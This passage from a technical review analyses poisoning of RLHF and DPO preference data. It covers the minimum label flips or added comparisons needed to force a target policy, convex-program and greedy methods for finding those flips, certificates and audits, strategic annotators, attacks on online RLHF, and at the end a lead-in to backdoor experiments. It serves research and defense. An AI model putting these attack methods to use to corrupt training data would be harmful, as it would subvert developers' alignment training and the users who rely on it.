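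Clean data offer no such resistance if no clean comparison varies the features that the target depends on. The term with N then disappears, and only the weight penalty limits the attack, so a few added comparisons may be enough however large the dataset is. This may partly explain why, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough even as the clean data grew a hundredfold, although that experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, not comparisons.

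The main theorem of Nika and colleagues for the KL-penalized case seems to imply the opposite, that gaps in the data make the attack harder, because its upper bound becomes very large when the clean data hardly vary in some direction. The bound grows this way because the proof bounds the attacker's weights using the least-covered direction. The theorem also states a term proportional to N where the proof gives N². The simpler bound above, with 2N‖ω‖, has neither problem.

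### What the attacker must know and be able to write

Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean dataset, the reference policy and the training method, including λ and β. This knowledge lets the attacker hit a target exactly. The 90 comparisons designed to produce ω = 5 when λ = 1 would produce a weight of about 12 if λ were really 0.1, and about 3.3 if it were 2. An attacker who wants particular probabilities would miss either way. But an attacker who only wants C to become common doesn't need to know λ precisely, and can allow for the uncertainty by adding extra comparisons.

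The assumption that the attacker can construct any feature difference is stronger. With thousands of features, many differences may not match any pair of responses that someone could write.

In the three-response example, the best comparison for the 90% target would favor C's feature and count against those of A and B by unequal amounts, and no actual pair does that. With β = 1, λ = 1 and no clean data, an attacker restricted to actual pairs needs about 714 comparisons instead of 103. The smallest such set has 36 comparisons labeled B over A and 678 labeled C over B. None compares C with A directly, because the final model would predict C over A with 99.94% confidence, so adding that comparison would barely change the fit.

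At low β, the restriction matters much less. With β = 0.1 and the same λ, a single comparison with C preferred to A raises C from 1% to 71%.

The counts also depend on the features staying fixed, but features normally change when a full network is trained. At β = 1, the small steps toward C save many comparisons only if the trained network still extrapolates linearly from them, and none of these theorems shows that it does.

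## Flipping labels to make a chosen policy optimal

An annotator who works through a fixed list of comparisons can corrupt the data only by giving false labels. Flipping labels takes fewer changes than adding ordinary comparisons. Suppose the target policy again raises response C from 1% to 90%, and the dataset has 1,000 comparisons of C with A, of which 10% prefer C. If the weight penalty λ is negligible, the attacker needs 577 flips or 1,785 additions at β = 0.1, and about 900 flips or almost 1.5 million additions at β = 1.

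An attacker who can't add comparisons can't make some target policies optimal, and the smallest set of flips that works for the others depends on which responses the dataset compares.

### What the fitted reward depends on

Suppose each comparison i has several labels, and let hᵢ be the share of them that prefer the first response. Let zᵢ be the feature difference between the two responses, so that a linear reward model with weights ω gives them a reward gap of ω·zᵢ. The average loss per label is

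hᵢ log(1 + e^(−ω·zᵢ)) + (1 − hᵢ) log(1 + e^(ω·zᵢ)) = log(1 + e^(ω·zᵢ)) − hᵢ ω·zᵢ.

The labels appear only in the last term. If every comparison has the same number of labels, the labels affect the total loss only through the sum Σ hᵢzᵢ, which has one entry per feature. Two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model and the same optimal policy. This remains true with the weight penalty, which doesn't involve the labels.

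If each response has its own feature, the sum gives the number of comparisons each response wins. Statisticians have long known that the Bradley–Terry model uses only these totals. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) illustrates this with a cycle. If k beats l, l beats m, and m beats k, reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged.

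The number of such harmless changes grows quickly with the number of responses. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise win rates, but the model has only n − 1 free parameters. Three responses give three rates and two parameters. Ten give 45 rates and nine parameters, which leaves an attacker 36 independent ways to rearrange the labels without affecting the fit.

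### A target that takes 100 flips instead of 126

Suppose annotators have honestly labeled 100 comparisons for each pair of the responses A, B and C. They preferred C to A 10% of the time, C to B 20%, and B to A 30%. With β = 0.1 and a negligible weight penalty, a policy trained on these labels would answer A more than 99.9% of the time.

The obvious attack changes each pair's win rate to the one that the target reward predicts. A cheaper attack matches only the total wins.

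| | Honest labels | Every rate matched | Only total wins matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| C preferred to A | 10% | 67.7% | 93.4% |
| C preferred to B | 20% | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| B preferred to A | 30% | 55.7% | 30% |
| Total wins for A, B, C | 160, 110, 30 | 77, 93, 130 | 77, 93, 130 |
| Flips | 0 | 126 | 100 |

Both attacks lead to the same fitted reward. No attack can produce this reward with appreciably fewer than 100 flips, because C needs 100 more wins and each flip adds at most one. The table allows fractions of a flip, but using whole numbers barely changes the result. Flipping 83 comparisons of C with A and 17 of C with B gives C a probability of 89.7% instead of 90%.

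However, the attack that uses fewer flips can be detected from the reward model's errors. In the corrupted data, C usually beats A, A usually beats B, and B usually beats C. The reward model can't represent this cycle, so its predictions are wrong by about 26 percentage points for every pair, while chance alone would typically cause an error of about 5 points. An attacker who makes another 26 flips avoids this, because the labels then fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

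This trace is hard to use in practice because honest preferences can also form cycles, and many datasets have only one label per comparison, which is too few to measure a pair's win rate.

### The cheapest corruption as a convex program

Kusaka and colleagues turn the search for a cheaper attack into an optimization problem for any fixed set of features. The attacker starts with label shares aᵢ that would produce the desired reward, perhaps taken from an existing attack. The problem is to find the smallest changes cᵢ to the honest shares that have the same effect:

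minimize Σ|cᵢ| subject to Σ cᵢzᵢ = Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)zᵢ and 0 ≤ hᵢ + cᵢ ≤ 1.

The equation keeps the fitted reward the same, and the inequalities keep every share between 0 and 1. This is a convex program, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. Because the objective is a sum of absolute values, the problem can also be rewritten as a linear program, which standard software can solve.

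Kusaka and colleagues assume in their theory that label shares can take any value between 0 and 1, although real labels come in whole numbers, and that the developer finds the exact minimum of the loss. The theory also requires the dataset to be varied enough to determine the reward. They confirmed that all the language-model features in their experiments met this condition.

They also prove bounds on the minimum cost. Let p be the part of the planned change a − h that affects the fit. Mathematically, p is the closest list of numbers to a − h that has the form ω·zᵢ for some weights ω. The minimum cost is at least

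Σ pᵢ² / max|pᵢ|.

This follows from the equation in the program, which gives every valid change c the same part p that affects the fit. So Σ pᵢ² = Σ cᵢpᵢ, which is at most Σ|cᵢ| times the largest |pᵢ|.

If adding p to the honest shares keeps them all between 0 and 1, then p is a valid change, and the minimum total change is at most Σ|pᵢ|. Otherwise, the upper bound uses a mixture of p and the original change. In the example, p raises the three shares by 61, 39 and 22 percentage points. With 100 labels per pair, the minimum is 100 flips, between the lower bound of 94 and the upper bound of 122.

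The upper bound is less useful when each comparison has only one label, because the attacker's shares are then all 0 or 1. If adding p would push any share outside that range, the bound is just the cost of the original attack. In simulations, Σ|pᵢ| was still a good estimate of the upper limit whenever it was below the original attack's cost, and it was about three to four times the lower bound.

### Why many comparisons and few features help the attacker

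With N comparisons and n features, the equation in the program imposes at most n conditions on N label shares. The larger N is relative to n, the more freedom the attacker has to replace label changes with others that add less to the program's objective.

Kusaka and colleagues tested this on randomly generated features, using both random flips and a targeted attack. They could reduce the number of flips once there were more than about five times as many comparisons as features. For random flips, a rough calculation gives a similar threshold. If 10% of labels are flipped, the original number of flips is 0.1N, while Σ|pᵢ| is about 0.25√(nN), which is smaller once N exceeds 6.4n.

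Rounding also matters less when there are many comparisons. A linear program with n equations has an optimal solution in which at most n shares lie strictly between their original values and the limits of 0 and 1. If each comparison has a single label, all the other labels are either unchanged or flipped. In the simulations with one label per comparison, rounding could change the reward model's predictions by as little as 10% of the attack's effect when N was large enough.

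More features can therefore protect the developer. Kusaka and colleagues prove that if one set of features can represent every pattern of reward gaps that another can, an attacker must flip at least as many labels to reach the same target with the richer set. A larger model isn't necessarily safer than a smaller one, because the smaller model's features may represent patterns that the larger model's can't.

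### When training also changes the features

When training changes the features as well, the labels may no longer determine a single reward model. Kusaka and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if the target reward is one of those that minimize the loss.

A lower bound on the cost still exists. If the target reward minimizes the loss, then multiplying all its scores by a number slightly above or below 1 can't reduce the loss. This gives one condition:

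Σ cᵢrᵢ = Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the target reward gap in comparison i. An attacker who had to satisfy only this condition would flip the comparisons with the largest target gaps first. In the three-response example, this would take 97 flips instead of 100. The saving could be much larger for a language model, where one condition would replace thousands.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that training will find the target, since a flexible network may fit the corrupted labels better with some other reward. Kusaka and colleagues say that an attack with so few flips won't work in practice and that the bound may be too conservative for planning a defense. If the target reward's features are known, the fixed-feature program gives an upper bound on the number of flips needed, but only under the same generous definition of success.

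### Savings on real preference data

Kusaka and colleagues tested whether fewer flips could have the same effect after full training. They started with RLHFPoison, an existing attack that makes a model's answers longer, which flipped 5% of the training labels. They used the program to find fewer flips with the same predicted effect, then trained language models with DPO on both versions. The program used only the features from before training, although training changed the whole network.

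In the table, the length columns show how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
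| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. The program saved nothing on a third dataset, where the models had more features than the roughly 3,000 training comparisons.

The effect on the trained models is less predictable. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the number of flips fell from about 8,000 to 5,600, but the increase in length also fell by half. For Llama-2-13B on PKU-SafeRLHF, fewer flips produced longer answers. If the features had stayed fixed, the program would have preserved the reward except for rounding, so these differences suggest how far full training can depart from the theory. The results for the two Llama models on HH-RLHF are also noisy, with standard errors of up to 55 percentage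 points.

### Flips have a constant effect on the DPO gradient

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies the same kind of corruption for DPO with a log-linear policy. Let u be the policy's parameters minus those of the reference policy, and now let zᵢ be the feature difference between the preferred response and the other one. The comparison contributes

−β σ(−βu·zᵢ) zᵢ

to the gradient of the loss. After a flip, it contributes +β σ(βu·zᵢ) zᵢ. The two σ terms add up to 1, so the flip changes the gradient by exactly βzᵢ, whatever the current policy is.

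Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. The target becomes optimal if the flips cancel this gradient:

Σ βzᵢ = −g,

where the sum runs over the flipped comparisons. This is equivalent to the equation that Kusaka and colleagues use. The difference is that each label must now be either flipped or left alone, with no fractions allowed. The attacker has to choose as few vectors as possible from a fixed collection so that they add up to a given vector, which is called a binary sparse approximation problem.

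This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of comparisons. That offers little protection, because an attacker rarely needs the exact minimum or target. The fractional version is easy to solve, and rounding its solution adds little error when there are many more comparisons than features. An approximate answer is also good enough for the policy. If the flips leave a gradient of length ε at the target, the trained parameters are within ε/m of the target, where m ≥ λ is the minimum curvature of the loss.

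An attacker cannot reach some targets even with unlimited flips. In the three-response example with β = 1 and λ = 1, C would need about 203 wins, but it appears in only 200 comparisons. Relabeling can raise C's probability to at most about 71%.

### A lower bound and its dependence on β

With feature vectors no longer than 1, one flip can change the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

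‖g‖/(2β)

flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* notes that a smaller β weakens each flip, so that canceling a fixed gradient may take more flips. But g also depends on β. Written out, it is

g = β Σ [σ(βu·zᵢ) − 1] zᵢ + λu,

where u now belongs to the target policy and the sum runs over all the clean comparisons. When λ is negligible, the factor β in front of the sum cancels the one in the lower bound. What remains is how strongly the clean labels disagree with the preferences that the target implies, and this disagreement can grow with β because the target then implies more extreme preferences.

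In the example with negligible λ, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases the lower bound from 66 flips to 114 and the true minimum from 100 to about 230. The attacker needs more than twice as many flips even though each one changes the gradient ten times as much.

A larger λ can reverse this. Without clean comparisons, the weight penalty adds λ‖u‖/(2β) to the bound, a term that grows as β shrinks. With λ = 1 and the clean comparisons included, the bound at β = 0.1 rises from 66 to 92, and the true minimum for DPO rises from 100 to 167.

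### Certificates that K flips are not enough

The same paper gives two tests that can rule out every attack with at most K flips. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the possible gradient changes βzᵢ, and let ‖V‖ be its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. No set of K flips can make the target exactly optimal if

‖g‖ > √K ‖V‖.

The second test also uses the directions of the gradient changes. Let L be the length of the longest one, and let γ be the coherence, the largest absolute value of the cosine of the angle between any two of them. K flips are not enough if

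‖g‖² > L² [K + γK(K − 1)].

If the attacker can accept a leftover gradient of length ε, then ‖g‖ − ε replaces ‖g‖ in both tests.

Coherence matters because flips that point in similar directions reinforce each other. Ten flips can change the gradient by at most 3.2 times the length of the longest flip if γ = 0, 5.8 times if γ = 0.26, and 9.1 times if γ = 0.81.

In the three-response example with β = 0.1 and negligible λ, the spectral test rules out attacks with up to 57 flips, and the coherence test rules out attacks with up to 92. The tests don't rule out every impossible attack. Neither rules out an attack with 93 flips, but the attacker needs 100.

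These certificates apply to only one set of target parameters. Other parameters might produce nearly the same policy, or a different one that is just as harmful, so a thorough check would need to consider a range of targets.

### Tests on Stanford Human Preferences

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* tests these ideas on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of comparisons between responses. The experimenters fitted a log-linear policy with β = 1, using 768 features from DistilBERT, a small language model that stayed fixed during training. They secretly flipped a few labels at random and used the result as the target, rather than choosing a harmful one. They then checked whether two search methods could find the same flips. One method uses techniques for finding short vectors in a lattice, and the other greedily picks one flip at a time.

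In a test with 50 comparisons and seven secretly flipped labels, the lattice and greedy methods both found all seven flips. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method took 0.00014 seconds. Training on the corrupted labels moved the policy about 0.22 from the one trained on clean labels, where the maximum possible distance is 2. This is a modest change for flipping 14% of the labels.

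The greedy method also searched for ten secret flips among 401 comparisons. It found more of them in a subset chosen for low coherence (0.26) than in a random subset (0.81). The theory guarantees success for at most two flips in the first subset and one in the second, so the method worked well beyond its guarantee.

The distance between the policy found by the search and the intended policy stayed near 0.012 even when the search missed many of the secret flips. Different sets of flips can evidently lead to similar policies, so an auditor who looks for one pattern of false labels could miss another that is equally effective.

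The experiment shows that an attacker who knows the features can find a small set of effective flips when one exists. It doesn't show how many flips a harmful target would take, because the targets came from small sets of flips in the first place. Nor does it test a full language model. For a general network, a flip changes the gradient by

β [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)],

which usually varies during training. Flips can still cancel the gradient at a chosen target, but training may settle somewhere else. For a linear reward model the constant shift does hold, although the final policy then also depends on the reinforcement learning stage.

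### How an auditor could use the bounds

An auditor concerned about a particular target policy can check whether a single annotator could have caused it by solving the linear program with the other annotators' labels held fixed. If the program has no solution, that annotator could not have produced the target alone, at least for a learner with fixed features.

In the three-response example with β = 0.1, an annotator who labeled the same share of every pair would need to have labeled at least 59% of the comparisons to give C enough wins, even if they flipped every useful label. In a project divided evenly among 40 annotators, each would label only 2.5%. However, only comparisons that affect the target count toward the required share, and on a rare topic one person may have labeled most of them.

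The certificates are faster to check than the linear program, but weaker. For an exact target and the same learner, the program's minimum is at least as high as the lower bound from either certificate. The auditor can therefore start with the certificates and solve the program only for the targets they don't rule out.

These calculations all start from honest labels, but an auditor may have only the corrupted ones. The auditor can instead calculate how many of the observed labels would have to flip to produce a policy known to be acceptable. If that number is more than K, then K flips can't explain the difference between that policy and the one the developer obtained.

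*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a simpler measure that requires neither uncorrupted labels nor a target policy. Each comparison gets an impact score of β‖zᵢ‖, the size of the gradient change that flipping its label would cause. A flip only reverses the sign of zᵢ, so the score is the same whether or not someone has already corrupted the label. The paper uses the score for a trimming defense, but an auditor could also use it to decide which comparisons need a second label.

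The scores also bound the total damage. Any K flips change the gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores, and change the policy's parameters by at most that sum divided by the minimum curvature m. For log-linear policies with feature vectors no longer than 1, the KL divergence is at most half the square of the parameter change. With β = 0.1, ten flips change the gradient by at most 2. If m = 10, the parameters move by at most 0.2 and the KL divergence is at most 0.02 nats. The bound is very loose when the curvature is small, which happens when the data barely cover some direction and the weight penalty is weak.

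High scores are not a reliable sign of an attack. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, the flips in a targeted attack were not concentrated among the comparisons with the highest scores, so relabeling only those comparisons would leave many false labels in place.

Auditors can also look for fragile conclusions. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies public leaderboards that rank language models with the Bradley–Terry model. Its method estimates which votes most affect a ranking, removes them, and fits the scores again. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. On a dataset of about 50,000 votes, the check took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

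The method refits the scores, so every weakness it finds is real, but it can miss others. A certificate, by contrast, can prove that a small attack is impossible but not that one exists. The leaderboard study removed votes instead of flipping them, and it concerned rankings, which can change after a tiny shift in scores when two models are nearly tied.

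## Annotators who misreport to get the policy they want

Counts of label flips take the attacker's target as given. But an annotator may give false labels simply because they want the finished model to share their taste and expect other people's labels to outweigh their own. Such an annotator will stop lying if lying no longer helps, so a developer can try to make honesty each annotator's best strategy.

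*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) models k annotators whose rewards are linear in features the developer knows. Annotator i has private weights ωᵢ on these features and labels a fixed list of n comparisons. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the true weights if the annotator is honest and other weights if the annotator is strategic. Each annotator wants the trained policy to earn a high reward under their true weights, and the developer wants to maximize welfare, the average of these rewards across annotators. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

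The model assumes that each annotator has a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an answer on the spot. Annotators who do this have no preference to misreport, but their labels still affect the result. In two RLHF datasets, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

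### Exaggeration under an average and a median

Suppose Ana and Ben compare responses that differ only in formality. Ana gives formality a weight of +1, and Ben gives it −2. If the developer fits a weight for each of them and averages the two, the average is −0.5, and the policy with the highest reward is as casual as possible. If Ana labels as if her weight were +5, the average rises to +1.5, and the policy becomes as formal as possible. Ben can respond by labeling as if his weight were −10, and neither has a reason to stop exaggerating.

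Now suppose the developer takes the median, using the lower report when there are only two. The result is −2. Ana gains nothing by reporting +5 or any higher number, because Ben's report is still the lower one. She could change the result only by reporting less than −2, which would make the policy less formal. Ben has no reason to misreport because he already gets the policy he wants.

With a third annotator, the median no longer needs a convention to define it. If Cara's weight is +0.5, the median is +0.5 and the policy is formal, however much Ben exaggerates. But each unit of formality lowers the group's total reward by 0.5 (1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5), so a casual policy would have been better overall. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't account for how strongly people feel, which also means that a minority with very strong preferences can be outvoted.

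### What one annotator can do to existing methods

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for handling diverse preferences give annotators an incentive to misreport. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, fits a reward for each annotator and maximizes a cautious estimate of their average. Suppose Ana cares only about accuracy and Ben only about brevity. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on accuracy and zero on brevity. If both annotators are honest, the method chooses A, because its total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75.

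Ana can falsely report that she dislikes brevity as much as she likes accuracy. A's reported total then falls to 0.5, so the method chooses B. Ana's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to zero. The same lie can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off annotator, because it makes Ana look badly off under A.

The harm to the group can be much larger than the liar's gain. In a version of the paper's second example with 11 annotators, response A gives ten of them a reward of about 0.1 each and the eleventh nothing. Response B gives the eleventh 0.01 and the others nothing, but scores highly on a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims to care about that feature as much as the method allows, B narrowly wins, and the group's total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01. The loss approaches 100% as the liar's gain shrinks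 toward zero.

This example relies on the honest annotators having mild preferences. Each of the ten uses only a tenth of the weight the method allows, so one extreme report can match all of them. If all ten had preferences strong enough to use the full weight, a single liar could not outweigh them.

### The cost of making honesty optimal

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited comparisons. The proof treats training as an election with the responses as candidates. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners is strategyproof only if one voter always decides the result.

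Suppose 40 annotators each have a different favorite response, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and they all value a compromise response at 0.99. Following a single annotator removes the incentive to misreport, but it selects that person's favorite, so the average reward is 0.025 instead of 0.99. Choosing the annotator at random gives the same average. Restricting the choice to two responses in advance also removes the incentive, but this fails when both are bad.

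### A median of separately fitted rewards

Extra assumptions can make the trade-off less severe. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It works as follows:

1. Fit reward weights to each annotator's labels separately, with a confidence region around each estimate.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators.
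3. Score each policy by its lowest reward under any medians that the confidence regions allow, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The main assumption is that policies can vary each feature independently over its full range. Annotators then effectively vote on each feature separately, and the policy maximizes the feature if the median weight is positive and minimizes it if the median is negative. A false report can only move the median away from the side the annotator prefers. Real features rarely vary so freely. For instance, longer answers usually contain more detail.

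If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be optimal. But noisy labels can give an estimated weight the wrong sign, so the actual guarantee is approximate. With probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i gains at most a constant times

κᵢ √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )

by misreporting, where d is the number of features. Four times as many comparisons halve this bound. The coefficient κᵢ measures how poorly the annotator's comparisons cover the worst-covered policy. Because a lie could lead to any policy, this has to be an all-policy guarantee, which is of little use for a language model.

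When annotators are honest, the policy's welfare falls short of the optimum by at most an amount of order

√( d log(k/δ) / k ) + k κ\* √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n ),

where κ\* measures coverage of the best policy. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. Doubling their number requires four times as many labels from each of them to keep the second term roughly constant.

The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average as the number of annotators grows. This is true when preferences are distributed symmetrically, but not in general. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of +0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median is +0.1 and the average is −0.34, however many annotators there are. The method then rewards the feature even though it lowers total welfare.

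The method also has no KL penalty. Adding one would make the policy depend on the size of the median weight as well as its sign. Suppose β = 0.5 and the reference policy is equally likely to give a formal answer or a casual one, and the two differ by one unit of formality. Cara's honest weight of +0.5 is the median, and it makes 73% of answers formal. If she reports +1, that share rises to 88%, so she gains by exaggerating unless she also wants the model to stay close to the reference policy.

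### When the developer pools the labels

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's labels without tracking who gave them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyze this case for linear rewards. They assume that the mix of response pairs is the same in training and in use, and that the policy chooses between two responses with the probabilities the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts. The optimal policy does this if β = 1 and the reference policy assigns both responses equal probability.

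They summarize a model with reward weights ω by its impact,

ψ(ω) = E[ (σ(ω·z) − ½) z ],

where z is the feature difference between two responses and the average is over pairs. An annotator's welfare, compared with choosing at random, is ωᵢ·ψ. If each annotator labels the same mix of pairs, the impact of the pooled model is

Σ λᵢ ψ(ω̂ᵢ),

where λᵢ is an annotator's share of the labels and ω̂ᵢ is their reported weights. The pooled model therefore averages the impacts that separate models would have had. Multiplying the reported weights by any number above 1 makes an annotator better off, and a larger number is always better, so no report is optimal.

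Annotators can't state how strongly they prefer an answer in a binary label, but they can express it by how consistently they choose that answer. If Ana has a reward gap of +1 in favor of a formal answer, she honestly chooses it 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Ben, with a gap of −2, chooses it 12% of the time. If they provide equal numbers of labels, the pooled model answers formally 43% of the time. If Ana always chooses the formal answer, this rises to 56%, which is the most she can achieve. An annotator with her preferences but only 2.5% of the labels could change the result by less than one percentage point by doing the same.

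It's hard to call this dishonest, since Ana always picks the answer she likes better. If every annotator does this, nobody can exaggerate further, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof in this limit. Similarly, Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude changes to individual labels from their definition of misreporting because such changes can also correct noise.

A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response creates a different incentive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that pooled reward learning can act like a Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks responses by how many comparisons they win. Suppose three annotators prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to C to A. If each labels every pair once, B wins seven comparisons, A wins six and C wins two. With β near zero, the policy chooses B. If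 two of A's supporters falsely report that they prefer C to B, B drops to five wins and the policy chooses A, so they get the response they want by lying, even though nobody's labels are noisy.

One strategyproof alternative is a random dictatorship, in which the model answers each question as a randomly chosen annotator would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the average effect of this rule, or come arbitrarily close. In the worst case, the rule achieves almost none of the possible welfare, because a large majority with weak preferences outweighs a few people with strong ones. This pattern did not arise in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, and the rule lost only a limited fraction of the maximum welfare. The worst-case theorems may therefore overstate how much welfare is lost in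 practice by using a rule that gives annotators no reason to lie.

A developer can also accept some manipulation and limit its effect. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that, under its own method, a group that makes up a share w of the population cannot raise the probability of its favorite response above (1 + w)/2. This is weak protection against a small group, since 10% of the population might still raise its favorite response to a probability of 55%.

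### When the learner asks for labels as it trains

An online learner collects new labels during training, so the developer can track each annotator's record. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies annotators who want influence or pay. They report how likely an answer is to be correct, such as an answer about whether a road is congested, and sensors later reveal the truth.

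A poorly designed rule for weighting annotators encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose the truth is 0 or 1, and a report earns a weight of 1 if it is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and zero otherwise. An annotator who believes there is a 60% chance that the truth is 1 expects to earn 0.3 by reporting 0.6, but 0.6 by reporting 0.8. Hao and Duan instead multiply each annotator's weight by 1 minus a small constant times their squared error. An honest report has the lowest expected squared error, so it earns the highest expected weight.

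With N annotators and T rounds, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single annotator by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For ten annotators, the bound is 0.10 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000. Taking the median also encourages honesty, but it doesn't identify the most accurate annotator, so its excess error per round may not shrink.

Most preference labels, such as judgments of tone, cannot later be checked against a correct answer. The theorem also assumes that annotators care only about their weight. Someone who wants a particular policy could earn weight by honestly answering questions the platform can check, then use that weight to influence the results on questions it cannot check.

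Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, study an attacker who intercepts labels to make the learner adopt a target policy. The learner keeps every reward function that fits the labels so far. It requests labels for a new trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions) only if these reward functions disagree about it. It then asks for m comparisons between the new trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory.

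The attacker leaves the labels alone for trajectories the target policy could produce, and makes all others look worthless. The target policy is then optimal under the false reward. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels the attacker must alter is at most of order

d² / (ε²α²),

where d now measures how varied the possible reward functions are, ε is the allowed shortfall in reward, and α is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of rewards.

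This bound doesn't grow with the length of training, because the learner stops requesting labels once they have determined the reward. It then acts on the false reward without further intervention by the attacker. The attacker also benefits from leaving the target policy's trajectories alone, because the learner sees more of them as it adopts that policy. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters feedback on the target policy's actions may have to keep doing so for as long as the learner follows it.

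In a simulation on an 11 × 11 grid, the attack made a learner move down, the action with the lowest true reward, instead of right, the action with the highest. The number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of trajectories. But a number that is small relative to the amount of training can still be enormous. With the parameters given for the paper's defense experiment on the same grid, m is about eight trillion comparisons for each action the learner asks about.

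The attack is also less general than the paper's theorem suggests. In the theorem, the learned policy is within ε/H of the target, where H is the maximum reward of a trajectory, but the proof assumes that every trajectory of the target policy earns this maximum. If those trajectories earn only r, the same argument gives a bound of ε/r. It gives no guarantee for a target policy with no true value, because every trajectory then looks equally worthless. An attacker who wants such a policy must also alter the labels on that policy's trajectories to make them look good.

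Yang, Lyu and colleagues also propose a defense for a learner that knows C, the maximum number of labels the attacker can alter per trajectory. The learner raises its reward estimates to encourage exploration and requests at least 32C√d/(αε₀) comparisons per trajectory, where ε₀ is the precision it needs. With the grid's parameters, this limits the attacker to about six labels in ten million. In the experiment, the attacker altered exactly that share, and the learner still found the best policy. But so few false labels barely change the average result of the comparisons, so a learner without the defense might have found it too. No defense works if the attacker can alter any number of labels.

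### Strategic annotators and saboteurs

Strategic annotators lie to get a policy they prefer, so a developer can remove their motive with a rule under which lying doesn't get them a better one. Such a rule won't deter saboteurs, who want to cause harm or serve someone else's purpose. Saboteurs can also choose each label separately, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that even false labels follow some linear reward.

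Under a strategyproof rule, honest annotators still cannot gain by misreporting when saboteurs are present, because the definition of strategyproofness allows the other annotators to report anything. The welfare guarantee no longer applies, because it requires every annotator to be honest or to follow a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. The median gives partial protection, since the median weight on each feature stays within the range of the honest weights if saboteurs are a minority. But if honest annotators split 18 to 17 on a feature, five saboteurs can decide the outcome.

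Guarantees that hold regardless of motive apply to both kinds of annotator. Minimum flip counts limit what any set of false labels can achieve. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) seek a near-optimal policy when a fixed fraction of comparisons is corrupt for any reason. But such guarantees are useful only if that fraction is small. When a training method rewards exaggeration, every annotator has a reason to misreport, and the corrupt fraction could approach 100%.

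## What poisoning experiments on language models measured

In experiments on reward models and language models, corrupting 0.3% of the comparisons was sometimes enough for an attack to succeed almost completely, while corrupting 10% sometimes achieved little. The result depends on what the attacker wants, which training stage the false data enter, how the experimenters measure success, and what the clean data contain. Most of the experiments plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue.

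### Corrupted comparisons in reward models and DPO

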